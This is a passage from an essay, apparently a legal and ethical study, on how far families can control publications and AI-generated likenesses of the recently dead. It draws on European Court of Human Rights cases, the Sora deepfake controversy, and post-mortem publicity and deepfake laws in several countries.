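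François Mitterrand's doctor, Claude Gubler, wrote a book revealing that the French president had learned he had cancer in 1981, a few months after his election, and had hidden it for years while issuing health bulletins. Mitterrand died on 8 January 1996. The book went on sale nine days later, and the next day a judge halted its distribution at the request of his widow and children. That October another court made the ban permanent and awarded the family damages. On appeal, judges ruled that the relatives could sue to protect their own private lives but not Mitterrand's.

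In *Éditions Plon v. France* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights accepted the temporary ban but held that the permanent one violated Article 10. Much depended on timing, according to the Global Health and Human Rights Database. The first judge ruled barely ten days after Mitterrand's death, but nine months later there was no longer a pressing need for a ban. By then 40,000 copies had sold and other media had reported their contents. The Court also thought that the public's interest in discussing Mitterrand's presidency grew stronger as time passed after his death.

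In February 1998 a gunman shot Claude Erignac, France's prefect in Corsica, on a street in Ajaccio. Within a week the magazine Paris Match was selling an issue with a two-page photograph of his body. His widow and children asked the courts to seize every copy. The courts thought this excessive and instead ordered the magazine to print a statement that it had published the picture without the consent of the family, who considered it an intrusion. In *Hachette Filipacchi Associés v. France* (2007), the European Court of Human Rights upheld that order by five votes to two. The majority stressed that the issue was dated only thirteen days after the murder and ten days after the funeral, that the death had been violent, and that the family had expressly objected. They also thought the order was about the mildest available.

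The French courts gave different reasons for the order. The first judge relied mainly on the family's feelings, the appeal court on their private life, and the highest court on human dignity. The reason matters because it affects who could have given permission. A widow who wanted the world to see what the killers had done could have allowed the picture if the wrong was hurting the family, but it is less clear that she could have if the wrong was disregard for Erignac's dignity.

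Judge Loucaides, dissenting, objected that people could block almost any publication if hurt feelings were enough. He wanted an objective test of whether publication could reasonably be expected to cause such hurt. He then applied it harshly, calling the family's reaction exaggerated because the article condemned the murder and television had already shown the picture. The test is a good one, but it favours the family, because most widows would find it very painful to see their husband's body on a news-stand within a week of his murder, even with a sympathetic caption.

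A New York court had applied something like Loucaides's test in 1895, in a case that *Favish* quotes for its statement that the right belongs to the living. The relative in that case wanted to stop a women's group from exhibiting a statue of a dead philanthropist. He lost because the judges did not think such an honour would distress a reasonable relative.

*Société de Conception de Presse et d'Édition v. France* (2016) concerned a young man who died of his injuries after kidnappers tortured him for three weeks. Three years later, as the kidnappers' trial opened, a magazine printed a photograph of him in shackles. French judges ordered it to black out the picture in every copy on sale, and the Strasbourg court again found no violation. Tomlinson (2016), in *Case law Strasbourg Societe de Conception de Presse v France*, notes that the judges assumed, without analysing the point, that the mother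 and sisters had Article 8 rights at stake. The Court has never fully explained why a picture of one person invades the private life of another. The US Supreme Court's answer, that people have a personal stake in mourning their dead, is probably the best available.

### Insults, footballers and Stalin

In the French cases, relatives objected to the publication of pictures and medical secrets. Other families have complained to the European Court of Human Rights about statements that damaged a dead person's reputation.

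Liese Prokop, Austria's interior minister, died suddenly on New Year's Eve 2006. The next day Michael Genner, who worked for an asylum charity, published an article in which he called her death good news and described her as a minister for torture and deportation. Her widower brought a private prosecution for defamation, and an Austrian court fined Genner. The European Court of Human Rights upheld the conviction in *Genner v. Austria* (2016). The judges accepted that politicians must tolerate harsh criticism, but gave weight to the article's publication on the first day of the family's mourning and to the lack of a factual basis for his worst accusations.

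*Putistin v. Ukraine* (2013) concerned a 2001 newspaper article about a football match played in Kyiv in 1942 between local players and a German team. The article suggested that some of the local players had collaborated with the Gestapo, and the son of one player said that this smeared his father. The Court accepted that an attack on a dead relative's reputation can affect a living person's identity and private life, which Article 8 protects. But it found the effect on the son too remote, because the article had not named his father and few readers could have connected his father with the allegation.

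In *Dzhugashvili v. Russia* (2014), Stalin's grandson complained that Russian courts would not protect his grandfather's reputation from articles in the newspaper Novaya Gazeta, one of which called Stalin a "bloodthirsty cannibal". The Court rejected the complaint without a full hearing. It distinguished attacks on private individuals, whose reputation is part of their family's, from criticism of public figures, who expose themselves to scrutiny by taking power. The articles also concerned crimes of great historical importance, including the massacre of Polish prisoners at Katyn.

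| Case | When | Dead person's role | Result for the family |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Genner* | One day after the death | Government minister | Won |
| *Plon*, temporary ban | Ten days | President | Won |
| *Hachette* | Thirteen days | Senior official | Won |
| *Plon*, permanent ban | Nine months | President | Lost |
| *Société de Conception* | Three years | Private individual | Won |
| *Favish* | More than ten years | White House lawyer | Won |
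| *Dzhugashvili* | More than fifty years | Dictator | Lost |
| *Putistin* | 59 years after the match | Footballer | Lost |

### Why time should matter

These cases depended more on what had changed over time than on how much time had passed. The Foster family won even after ten years because a photograph of a brother's body was still painful to see, and Favish could not show that the public would learn anything from it. In Mitterrand's case, after only nine months, his illness was no longer secret and people in France had begun to argue about whether their president had deceived them.

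In the years after a death, the shock usually passes, secrets come out, historians need the material, and the surviving relatives are more distant ones. When these changes have not happened, a relative's claim should not weaken merely because time has passed. German courts reason similarly when they let the protection of a dead person's dignity fade, except that they look at the public's memory of the person rather than at the family.

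How long a claim lasts also depends on what the family is asking for. If a widow asks an editor to wait until after the funeral, her reason expires once the funeral is over. But a father who asks people not to re-enact his daughter's death may have the same reason in thirty years' time.

### The Bulger campaign

In February 1993 two ten-year-old boys abducted two-year-old James Bulger from a shopping centre in Merseyside, then tortured and killed him. In 2025, TikTok accounts were posting AI-made clips that animated his face and had him describe how he died. According to the BBC's *James Bulger's mum seeks AI law to curb clips of murder victims*, some accounts used the same format for murder victims from around the world, apparently to earn money from views.

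James Bulger's mother, Denise Fergus, said that the image "stays with you". In The Independent's *James Bulger’s mother hits out at ‘disgusting’ AI videos of murdered son*, she said the clips forced her to relive the murder. She objected to the use of a dead child's face to tell the story, but LBC's *Vile TikToks show animated James Bulger tells viewers how he was murdered* quotes her as having no problem with people telling a story that everyone already knows.

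Fergus's complaint is like that of the Challenger families, who could not stop anyone from reading the transcript but did not want people to hear the crew's voices. The usual reasons for letting claims fade do not defeat it. The clips reveal no secret and give historians nothing that a written account would not. Their testimony is also invented, since a two-year-old could not have described his own abduction this way. The only opposing interests are the viewers' curiosity and the makers' income, and a mother's distress easily outweighs both, even after three decades.

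Her case suggests that the claim should last as long as the relatives who knew the dead person are alive, rather than for a fixed number of years. A parent may live for fifty years after a child's death. Nobody who knew the victims of a Victorian murderer is still alive. A great-great-grandchild may dislike a ghoulish video about them, but she is not mourning them.

Fergus asked the government for a new law in 2025. It replied that such clips already count as illegal content under the Online Safety Act where posting them is an offence, and a government source told the BBC that anyone who posted them could be prosecuted under the Communications Act for obscene or gross material. Neither Act gives a mother a claim of her own. TikTok, YouTube and Instagram removed the clips the BBC had found, and YouTube's rules prohibit realistic simulations of dead people describing their deaths. But Ofcom,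 the regulator, can act only against companies that neglect their duties under the Online Safety Act, and it cannot order a company to take down a particular video.

By late 2026, the law had still not met her demand. In March, the government promised a summer consultation on unauthorised digital replicas, according to a statement republished by Parallel Parliament (2026). The MP Chi Onwurah has proposed a ban on making a "digital twin" of anyone without their explicit consent, but her *Personal Data (Digital Twin)* lists dead people among the possible exemptions, so the ban might not help James. Euronews' *Judi Dench and Cate Blanchett among actors urging UK government* (2026) reports that on 30 November actors were still asking ministers to create personality rights against deepfakes.

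Jemimah Steinfeld of Index on Censorship, which campaigns for free expression, sympathised with Fergus but doubted that Britain needed another law. She told the BBC that the clips seemed to be illegal already and that a broader ban could catch legitimate videos. Her concern about a broader ban is justified. A rule like YouTube's, if it had no exception for consent, might also prohibit the recreation of Joaquin Oliver that his parents made for their campaign against gun violence. A narrower law could let close relatives demand the removal of realistic simulations of a victim's death, but leave documentaries and written accounts alone. It would give Fergus what she asked for without relying on a prosecutor to decide that a clip is offensive enough to be illegal.

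### Why families should not have a veto

Families sometimes suppress things the public ought to know. Gubler's book described how a president and his doctors had misled the country about his health, and the president's relatives kept it out of French bookshops for years. Gubler had broken a doctor's duty of confidence, which was a good reason to punish him, but the family's grief was a much weaker reason to stop everyone else from reading the book. If Stalin's grandson had won, newspapers would have had to consult a dictator's descendants before describing his crimes.

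Distress is a poor guide to what people may publish, because true and fair statements can cause it too. Suppose investigators find that the engineer did leave a valve unsecured. His wife may suffer as much from the true report as she would have from a false one. Or suppose a man's parents are appalled that his obituary mentions his boyfriend. Their pain may be severe, but it gives them no right to have the boyfriend left out, and the boyfriend is grieving too.

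Satire of the powerful raises a further problem, because it is often most useful when it hurts most. In the days after a minister dies, her allies praise her on television and the public forms a view of her career. If critics must keep quiet out of respect for her family, the praise goes unanswered. This is why *Genner* is worrying. The judges could fairly object to unsupported accusations of torture, but a rule that protects politicians' families from bitter jokes during the first week would also shield the politicians' records from criticism. A cartoonist who mocks a dead minister's asylum policy is addressing the public about the use of power, which is different from sending the cartoon to her widower.

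Relatives have a stronger case when a publication intrudes on them more than its purpose requires. A newspaper could report Erignac's murder without showing his body, and a documentary can explain James Bulger's death without making him narrate it. But no one can report that a president hid his cancer without mentioning the cancer. This test will not settle every case, because pictures sometimes convey what words cannot. In 1955, Emmett Till's mother let the press photograph her murdered son's body so that Americans would see what racists had done to him.

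### When relatives disagree

The Supreme Court in *Favish* cited Sophocles' *Antigone* to show that a family's claim over its dead is ancient. Antigone insists on burying her brother against King Creon's orders. But Creon is uncle to them both, so the play is also about a family that disagrees over how to treat its dead.

Suppose the engineer's mother wants the editor to publish the video and his wife does not. If they were acting only as his representatives, somebody would have to decide which of them knew his wishes better or ranks first in law. But each also has her own interests, and his mother cannot consent to distress on his wife's behalf, just as one neighbour cannot consent to noise on behalf of another. This does not give every cousin a veto, because the weight of an objection depends on how close the person was to him and how hard the intrusion is to avoid. If his mother makes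 a private chatbot of him, his wife may hate the idea but never has to see it, whereas she can hardly escape it if his mother posts it where their friends will share it.

Official lists of relatives can also leave out people who loved the dead person. Mazarine Pingeot, one of the claimants against Gubler's publisher, was Mitterrand's daughter by a woman he had not married, and he had kept her existence from the public for most of her childhood. A rule that let only the widow speak for the family would have excluded her. The appeals court in Foster's case recognised people close to the dead "by blood or love". That test is broader and fits the reason for the claim better, though it is harder to apply than one based on marriage.

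A father who has not spoken to his son for twenty years may still grieve terribly, partly because of the estrangement, and nobody should send him pictures of the body. But he has much less claim to decide how others mourn a man he hardly knew. If he caused the estrangement by beating his son, he should have no say over whether a feature mentions the beatings, though he can demand that the account be accurate, as any living person can. A man who has killed his wife is an even clearer case. He may still be her next of kin on paper, so a service that automatically obeys the next of kin would let him control her image.

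Sometimes the dead person abused someone in the family. A woman may want to write about what her father did to her, while her brothers beg her to wait or say nothing. They may be entitled to some tact about when she tells their mother, but they can't require her silence, because the story is about her own life and she has already waited long enough.

### When relatives want what the dead person refused

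Suppose the engineer wrote that he never wanted anyone to make a talking version of him, and his mother now wants one badly. She cannot ask for it as his representative, so her claim must rest on her own grief. Someone who takes the indirect view must count that grief, but also the interests of everyone who wants such refusals to hold after their own deaths. Someone who thinks that duties can outlast rights will add that if he had a right to refuse while alive, his mother's need does not release anyone from respecting his refusal.

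Both views support the refusal here, and so do the court cases. *Favish* and *Hachette* protect families from what other people do with the dead, but they don't entitle families to make something new out of them. Refusing is also the only way to respect the son's wish not to be imitated, and his mother can mourn in other ways. Her position would be stronger if she needed information. If her grandchildren may have inherited a disease, or if she is trying to prove that the ferry company caused her son's death, his medical records and messages may be the only source. A general wish for privacy should usually give way to that need.

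The dead person may also have wanted something published that the family wants kept private. Suppose the engineer sent a journalist a recording about broken fire alarms and asked her to publish it if anything happened to him. After his death, his exhausted wife begs her not to. His wife could reasonably ask to hear the recording first and, if no other ferry is at risk, ask the journalist to wait until after the funeral. If other ferries have the same alarms, the journalist should not wait even that long.

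## Who may authorise a synthetic likeness of a dead person?

The editor who wants a video of the ferry engineer thanking his crewmates may believe he needs no one's permission. Companies and legislatures have tried rules that leave the choice to whoever makes the video, to the heirs, or to the person depicted, before they die. In less than three weeks, OpenAI moved from letting the maker decide towards letting the heirs decide.

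### The Sora case

OpenAI released Sora 2 on 30 September 2025, with an app that turned typed descriptions into realistic clips about ten seconds long. Living people had some control over the use of their faces. According to Michigan Public's *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after 'disrespectful depictions'*, new users recorded themselves from several angles and then chose whether others could put them in videos. But OpenAI let users depict dead "historical figures" without asking anyone, and clips of Princess Diana, Kurt Cobain, Malcolm X and many others soon appeared.

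Zelda Williams, the daughter of the actor Robin Williams, asked people to stop sending her AI videos of him. In Axios' *OpenAI's Sora deepfakes of Robin Williams, George Carlin spark outrage*, she objects partly for herself and partly for her father, saying "it's NOT what he'd want". Martin Luther King Jr.'s daughter Bernice also wrote, "Please stop." Kelly Carlin-McCall, the comedian George Carlin's daughter, got daily emails about videos of her father and found fighting them "overwhelming, and depressing". Malcolm X's daughter Ilyasah Shabazz told The Washington Post that the clips of him were disrespectful and hurtful.

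OpenAI replied that there were "strong free speech interests" in depicting historical figures, but that the estates of public figures who were "recently deceased" could ask it to block their likeness. It did not tell Axios what "recently" meant. Malcolm X died in 1965, King in 1968, Carlin in 2008 and Williams in 2014, so even a ten-year limit would have excluded all four families. The opt-out also covered only public figures, so it would not have helped someone like the engineer's wife.

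In mid-October OpenAI and King's estate announced that the company had blocked videos of him after users made clips of him stealing from a grocery store, speeding away from police and saying racist things. Their joint statement dropped the word "recently" and said that public figures and their families "should ultimately have control" over their likenesses. *OpenAI pauses AI-generated deepfakes of Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora 2* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025), which reported the statement, noted that OpenAI had not explained how it would tell a public figure from a historical one, or whether every family would have to ask separately.

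Bernice King answered the free-speech argument by writing that many of the clips "never rose to the level of free speech. They were foolishness." But a good deal of satire is foolish, and people are free to publish it. The clips' realism is a stronger objection. A clip of Martin Luther King Jr. robbing a shop makes an invented crime look like real footage and uses a racist stereotype, without criticising anything he did.

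OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it was "saying goodbye to the Sora app". According to AP (2026), the company told users in a short message that what they had made "mattered" and promised details about how to save it, but gave no reason for the closure. Disney, which had agreed to bring its characters to Sora, said that OpenAI was leaving the video business and shifting its priorities. AP reported the closure alongside the earlier outcry over deepfakes, but neither company said that the outcry was the cause, so the closure is weak evidence that grieving families can force a product off the market.

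### A right that heirs can inherit

Bernice King also pointed out that many states let an estate control a dead person's likeness, in some cases for 100 years. She was referring to the right of publicity, which exists mainly in US state law and covers commercial use of a person's name, voice or likeness. A famous face helps to sell things, so lawmakers treat permission to use it as a kind of property, which can pass to heirs. The right can continue after a singer's death in places where a defamation claim cannot, because her image can still earn money even though she can no longer feel insulted.

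The post-mortem right of publicity lasts 20 years after death in Virginia, 40 in New York and 70 in California, according to Ochoa's *New York’s New Post-Mortem Right of Publicity Law Comes Into Effect*. Courts usually apply the law of the place where the person lived at death. When the executor of Princess Diana's estate sued the Franklin Mint in California, the court applied English law, which has no such right, and dismissed the claims. Marilyn Monroe's home was in New York, which had no post-mortem right when she died, and the state's later law does not cover her.

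Ochoa thinks that celebrities should enter the public domain when they die. He doubts that New York's residents suffered much harm while the state had no right covering the likenesses of the dead, and he expects most of the benefit to go to corporations that bought the rights while the celebrities were alive. This is a reasonable objection to a right whose purpose is income, but it is less persuasive against the complaints of Williams and Carlin-McCall, who were not asking for a share of the proceeds.

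### New York

Section 50-f of New York's Civil Rights Law, reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. Civil Rights Law Section 50-F*, contains two prohibitions. One bars anyone from using the name, voice or likeness of a "deceased personality" on merchandise or in advertising without consent. A deceased personality is someone who lived in New York when they died and whose name, voice or likeness had commercial value at that time or acquired it because of the death.

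The other prohibition concerns digital replicas, which the law defines as highly realistic computer-generated representations that are readily identifiable as a person who did not perform. This prohibition protects only performers, meaning people who regularly acted, sang, danced or played an instrument for gain. Anyone who knowingly uses an unauthorised replica of a dead performer in a film, a recording or a live musical performance is liable for damages.

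The governor signed the current version on 11 December 2025, and it took effect at once (Levi, Ghaemmaghami and Kastelic, *Two Newly Enacted New York Laws Will Regulate Certain AI-Generated Images*). According to DWT's *New York State of Mind*, the old version made a replica unlawful only if the public was likely to think that the heirs had authorised it, and a producer could avoid liability by putting a disclaimer in the credits. The current version removes both defences. A studio must now get consent to have a dead star play a new fictional character, because the star would have been paid for such a role, but it doesn't need consent for a docudrama about the star's own life.

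Whoever received the right to a dead person's likeness by contract or will may authorise its use. If the dead person made no such arrangement, the right passes to the legal heirs, and those who together hold at least 51% of it decide for all of them. If three children inherit equally, two can license their mother's likeness over the objections of the third, who still receives a share of the money. If there is no arrangement and no heir, the right ends.

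Heirs must also register with the secretary of state, and they cannot sue over anything that happened before they registered. A studio negotiating over a film can wait for heirs to register, but a fake clip of a singer may do most of its damage within days of the death, when few families will have thought about registering.

The right lasts for 40 years, but only for people who died on or after 29 May 2021. Legislators put this cut-off in a separate part of the act that created the right, not in section 50-f itself. Ochoa believes they included it so that the film industry would accept the law. For now, everyone New York protects died fairly recently, although nobody designed the law with mourning in mind.

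The exceptions are broad. Replicas in satire, criticism, documentaries and biographical works need no consent, and neither do works that show performers as themselves, even with "some degree of fictionalization". The exception for performers shown as themselves doesn't cover live musical performances, so a promoter who wants a hologram of a dead singer to give a concert needs the heirs' consent. The law also exempts uses of a likeness in news, public affairs and sports programmes and in political campaigns.

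The law is poorly drafted in places. In 2021 Ochoa noticed a sentence that confines liability to merchandise and advertising, which would cancel the rule on replicas if courts took it literally, though he expected they would not. The amendment left that sentence in place. But legislators now define a dead performer as a kind of deceased personality, which probably settles Ochoa's question of whether the 40-year limit applies to replicas. The same change seems to exclude paid street musicians, whom Ochoa thought the old version covered, unless their names or voices have commercial value.

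### California, Tennessee and Congress

California's section 3344.1 prohibits unauthorised use on merchandise and in advertising in almost the same words as New York's law, but its protection lasts for 70 years after death. In 2024 the legislature passed AB 1836, which added a claim against people who make or distribute a digital replica of a dead personality in a film or sound recording without consent. Its exceptions resemble New York's, and it also requires that the person's likeness have commercial value, so it would not cover the treasurer whose voice a man with a grudge used to fake a confession.

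Tennessee gives everyone, famous or not, a right over their likeness that lasts for ten years after death and continues after that for as long as the heirs keep using the likeness commercially. The ELVIS Act of 2024 extended this right to voices. It also made people liable for knowingly sharing an unauthorised voice or likeness with the public, or for distributing software whose main purpose is to imitate a particular person without permission.

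The federal NO FAKES bill would apply a similar idea across the country. Donaldson (2026), in *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice*, reports that the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously in June 2026, leaving it to await a vote of the full Senate. The committee replaced the original wording, so details may differ from the version introduced in May. That version, the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), defines an individual as "a human being, living or dead" and gives each one a right over digital replicas of their voice and appearance. The right does not depend on commercial value or on whether the person who shares the replica makes money from it.

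After a death, the right would pass to heirs for ten years. They could renew it for five years at a time, up to a total of 70, if they showed that they had recently authorised public use of the person's voice or likeness. A family could therefore keep control for decades by licensing a dead actor to advertisers, but would lose it after ten years if it wanted everyone to leave him alone. The condition makes sense as a way to keep valuable property in use, but little sense as a way to spare distress to relatives such as Zelda Williams, whose father had been dead for eleven years when Sora appeared.

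Ten years would still be a great improvement for ordinary families. If the engineer had lived in New York, state law would have given his wife almost nothing, because his face had no obvious commercial value, he was not a performer, and the editor would call the video news. Under the federal bill she would inherit a right, though she might have to argue with the editor about the exception for "bona fide" news. The treasurer, who had no family, could have left the right to her charity in her will, though few people will think of doing that.

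The bill targets public sharing and products designed to imitate identified people. It would not stop the engineer's mother from making a synthetic video of him at home and keeping it private.

### Cyprus, Denmark and China

In March 2026 Cyprus became the first EU country to legislate expressly against deepfakes through copyright law. Wolters Kluwer's *Identity in the Age of Synthetic Doubles* explains that Law 29(I)/2026 forbids making available to the public a deepfake of any person's appearance, voice or behaviour without express consent, during the person's life and for 50 years afterwards. Victims can seek damages and injunctions, and offenders face criminal penalties. The commentary suggests that data-protection law may be a more natural remedy when nobody is making money from a deepfake. That may be right for the living, but the GDPR excludes the dead, so the new law matters more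 to a dead Cypriot's family than to a living Cypriot.

Cyprus largely copied a draft that Denmark had not yet passed. Danish parties had agreed on the idea in June 2025, and the government sent the EU a *Draft act amending the Copyright Act*, which was meant to apply from July 2026 but did not. The culture minister, Zenia Stampe, introduced a bill on 8 October 2026 and hoped it would take effect at the new year, as B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026) reported. The bill still needed parliament's approval, according to The News International's *Denmark moves to ban AI deepfakes shared without consent* (2026).

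The earlier Danish draft protects every natural person for 50 years after death, whether or not the person who shares the imitation profits from it. Its explanatory notes say the dead are included because imitations of them can offend their survivors and be used to spread misinformation. Both reasons concern the living, so a follower of Ernest Partridge, who based duties about the dead on the needs of survivors, could accept the rule.

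The Danish draft applies only to imitations that someone might confuse with reality. An alien with a man's features would not count and, according to the notes, a clip clearly marked as digitally generated usually would not either. New York, by contrast, abolished the disclaimer defence. A label prevents deception, but it does little for someone like Denise Fergus, who objected to seeing the face of her murdered son, James Bulger, animated at all. The Danish draft might not have covered the clips of him if their creators had labelled them.

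It is also unclear who can authorise a likeness after the person has died. The draft requires "the consent of the person being imitated", and its notes allow people to transfer consent and the right to later use by agreement. Taken literally, this would mean that nobody can authorise a new likeness of someone who died without agreeing to one, but heirs could do so if courts treat the right as an ordinary inheritance. Cypriot law is unclear too, because it does not mention licensing or transfer. Wolters Kluwer finds it more natural to allow both, since Cypriot copyright law does, but warns that an estate could then license a dead celebrity's likeness for uses the celebrity never authorised.

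In China, close relatives can already object under the Civil Code to misuse of a dead person's likeness. The draft rules of April 2026 on digital humans, which are separate from China's rules on human-like chatbots, would also require companies to get authorisation before using personal data to make a replica. For the dead, this will probably mean authorisation from relatives, since the Civil Code already gives them the right to complain. The draft's labelling requirement is less of a change. *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (2026), from the European Commission's IP Helpdesk, notes that labelling was already a large part of Chinese regulation.

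| Rule | Whom it protects | Years after death | Does it cover non-commercial sharing? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | People with commercial value who lived there; replicas of performers only | 40 | Only for performers' replicas, if at all | In force for deaths since 29 May 2021 |
| California | People with commercial value | 70 | Only for replicas in films and recordings | In force |
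| Tennessee | Everyone | 10, longer with commercial use | Yes, with exceptions | In force |
| NO FAKES (as introduced) | Everyone | 10, renewable up to 70 | Yes, with exceptions | Approved in committee, June 2026 |
| Cyprus | Everyone | 50 | Yes, except satire and criticism | Enacted March 2026 |
| Denmark (earlier draft) | Everyone | 50 | Yes, except satire and criticism | New bill introduced October 2026 |

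### Sexual deepfakes

An EU ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images applies from 2 December 2026, according to Wolters Kluwer. Mladina's *Prepoved globokih ponaredkov s spolno vsebino* (2026) describes non-consensual intimate images as pictures, video or audio showing a recognisable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexually explicit activity, without consent. This description doesn't specify whether the person must be alive. A dead person is still recognisable and has not consented, but a company could argue that a rule about consent covers only people able to give or refuse it.

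Because the ban applies to systems, it may in practice protect many of the dead whichever reading is right. A program that undresses people in photographs cannot detect whether a woman pictured died last month, so a developer who stops it from undressing living women will usually protect dead women too. The gap is more serious for a system built around one named woman known to be dead.

American law protects the dead unevenly against sexually explicit likenesses. The TAKE IT DOWN Act requires platforms to remove non-consensual intimate images within 48 hours of a valid notification, so its protection of the dead depends largely on whether a relative may send one. New York's section 50-f has an exception for works that show dead performers as themselves. A pornographer might try to use it, though other laws may still apply. The NO FAKES bill is better because it covers the dead and its exceptions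 for news, satire and biography do not apply to sexually explicit replicas.

Denmark's draft would cover publicly shared, realistic sexual deepfakes of dead people. Danish criminal law also forbids sharing images of people's private affairs without justification, and according to the draft's notes, this offence extends to the dead. The notes also describe a separate offence of manipulating someone's image, but do not mention the dead there.

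Barbara Baum Levenbook's view that degradation is bad for people even when they cannot know about it fits sexual likenesses of dead women well, though people can support a ban without accepting her view. A hedonist can point to the dead woman's children and to living women who dread the same treatment. But a ban based only on such reasons might let her heirs waive it, and a law that treats her likeness as ordinary property seems to allow that. It would be better to give heirs no power to authorise a sexual likeness. An adult film performer who clearly agreed to one while alive is a different case, because she made the choice herself.

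### Free expression

Critics of the NO FAKES bill worry mainly that platforms will remove lawful clips to avoid being sued. A platform is safe if it removes a clip after a complaint, but it could face an expensive lawsuit if it keeps the clip online, even if the clip is lawful. Ground News' *AI Deepfakes Bill Advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* lists the American Civil Liberties Union and the trade group NetChoice among the opponents, and quotes NetChoice's Amy Bos on the "dangerous financial incentive" to remove too much. Three Republican senators also raised First Amendment concerns before the committee voted, according to Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right*.

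The sponsors have made some concessions. *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*, from Senator Blackburn's office, lists a procedure for contesting a removal and an exemption for libraries, archives and research institutions. The bill also excludes documentaries, satire and criticism. These changes help a film-maker with a lawyer, but a teenager whose satirical clip of a dead president is removed may not bother to contest it, and a clip restored after three weeks is usually no longer topical. The sponsors could reduce the problem further by penalising estates that make careless complaints.

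Denmark and Cyprus both exempt satire and criticism from their restrictions on imitations, unless the imitation amounts to misinformation that seriously endangers other people's rights or interests. The main worry about free expression is how far this limit reaches. Folketinget's *Kulturudvalget (KUU) Alm. del*, a record of questions to the minister in the Danish parliament, records a complaint by the think tank Justitia that Danish law does not clearly define "misinformation". Wolters Kluwer asks whether, under the Cypriot version, a satirical deepfake of a minister is disinformation because it shows something untrue, or protected because its falsity is the joke.

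The Danish government says that obvious or clearly marked satire poses no serious risk, and that courts will weigh each case. Stampe conceded to B.T. that the line would be hard to draw. A video made from her photograph appeared to show her speaking, and she found it deeply intrusive even though it might have been labelled as satire. According to Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026), the October bill kept both the exception for satire and the limit on it.

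The limit should apply less often when the target is dead. A faked video of a living politician can make her lose an election or expose her to violence. If the politician died in 1990, a fake can still do harm by misleading the public about history, but historians have time to correct it. The danger is greater in the weeks just after a death, because people may still act on what they think the dead person said. A realistic fake of a murdered politician naming her killers could lead people to attack an innocent man.

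### Is copyright the wrong tool?

The copyright scholar Bernt Hugenholtz objects to placing protection from deepfakes in copyright law. He argues that legislators create intellectual property so that people can trade it, and that this approach therefore treats deepfakes as "a new licensing opportunity" when the complaint was about dignity. The Wolters Kluwer commentary that quotes him favours keeping a core of dignity that no licence can override and regulating what happens after death, neither of which Cyprus did.

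According to Karttunen's *The Danish approach to copyright and deepfakes*, Danish officials say they never meant to give citizens a copyright in their faces. They chose the Copyright Act partly because it already covers much of the material people use to make imitations. They also wanted a clear rule that victims could cite when reporting a clip as illegal content under the EU's Digital Services Act. They kept the new right out of Denmark's collective licensing system because a person's features are so closely tied to the person. Karttunen adds that some experts see little value in another right when Denmark already has rules on identity theft, marketing and personal data. Karttunen also notes that platforms would have to block an illegal clip only for users in Denmark.

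The officials reasonably answer that a living person who does not want to license her face can refuse, whatever statute the right appears in. Hugenholtz's objection is much stronger for the dead, who cannot refuse. If their likeness is tradable, an heir with debts has a reason to sell it. Ochoa cites Professor Rothman on a further danger in the American laws, which let a corporation that buys a dead celebrity's rights enforce them against the celebrity's own family.

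### Three defaults

Most people die without having said whether anyone may recreate them, so the rule for them matters more than the rule for people who left instructions. OpenAI let users depict the dead until an estate objected. This approach suits the long dead, whose heirs nobody can find, and lets historians and satirists work without permission. But it leaves families to monitor the internet for clips they would rather not see, which Carlin-McCall found overwhelming. By the time they object, strangers have already seen the clip, and nobody objects for people like the treasurer.

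Laws that require consent can work in much the same way in practice. Under the NO FAKES bill as introduced, a platform that hosts other people's videos becomes liable only after it receives a notice or court order, or deliberately avoids one. A company is not liable merely for offering a general-purpose video model that can imitate anyone. An app like Sora could therefore keep letting users generate videos of dead actors and wait for complaints. The users would be breaking the law if they knowingly shared unauthorised replicas. A developer who wants to respect the rule, and not just comply with it, would have to ask about permission before generating the clip.

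A second possible default forbids any realistic public likeness unless the dead person agreed to it in life. An experiment that Masaki Iwasaki published in 2023 gives this some support. He asked American adults about a company's offer to digitally recreate a woman in her twenties who had died in a car accident. He randomly assigned participants to read either that she had consented or that she had refused. Of those who read that she had consented, 58% found the recreation socially acceptable, compared with 3% of those who read that she had refused. When asked about themselves, 59% of participants did not want anyone to recreate them.

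The large gap shows that people care about refusals, but not what they think should happen when someone leaves no instructions, since each group read about a clear answer. The 59% is more useful because, if most people who leave no instructions would have refused, a default of no matches more of their wishes than a default of yes. Still, the participants answered before tools like Sora existed, and a full digital recreation goes much further than a ten-second clip.

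Requiring the dead person's own consent protects people without families as well as those with them, but almost nobody who has already died gave it. Under this rule, the parents of Joaquin Oliver, a student killed in the Parkland school shooting, could not have used his likeness in their campaign for gun control. Some people will think that is right because he never chose to campaign, while others will think his parents knew well enough what he would have wanted to say about the shooting.

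The third default would let the heirs decide. They often know what the dead person liked, and they suffer most from a bad likeness. But inheritance is a poor guide to who knew the dead person or who would be hurt. An estranged father may inherit from the son he beat, and a company may own the rights to the likeness of a woman none of its staff ever met. Heirs also have a financial interest in consenting, and their consent does not show that the dead person would have agreed.

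For the recently dead, the best rule combines the second and third defaults. If the person refused, nobody should be able to overrule them. If the person never expressed a wish, a realistic likeness should stay out of public view unless the closest relatives agree, and their agreement should count for less the further the likeness departs from anything the person said or did. A widow can reasonably let a broadcaster restore a damaged recording of her husband's speech, but her agreement should count for much less if the broadcaster wants to write him a new one. If the person expressed no wish and left no close relatives, the likeness should stay out of public view. Once everyone who knew the person has died, OpenAI's original default becomes much easier to defend.

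Under this rule, the editor has to ask the engineer's wife, and possibly his parents, before publishing the video. Even if they agree, the thanks in it would be the editor's words, not the engineer's. If they refuse, the editor can still ask the crewmates what the engineer said to them.

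## What should limit AI-made news features and public statements about the recently dead?

The editor also wants a written feature about the ferry engineer, and he doesn't need anyone's permission for that. Newspapers have always written about the recently dead without asking their families. If they needed permission, a grieving family could keep a dangerous ferry out of the news. But the law gives the editor little reason to be careful about the engineer, because in most places libel law doesn't protect the dead. Most of the limits therefore have to come from journalists' own codes and from the companies that supply the software.

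### Mistakes in text

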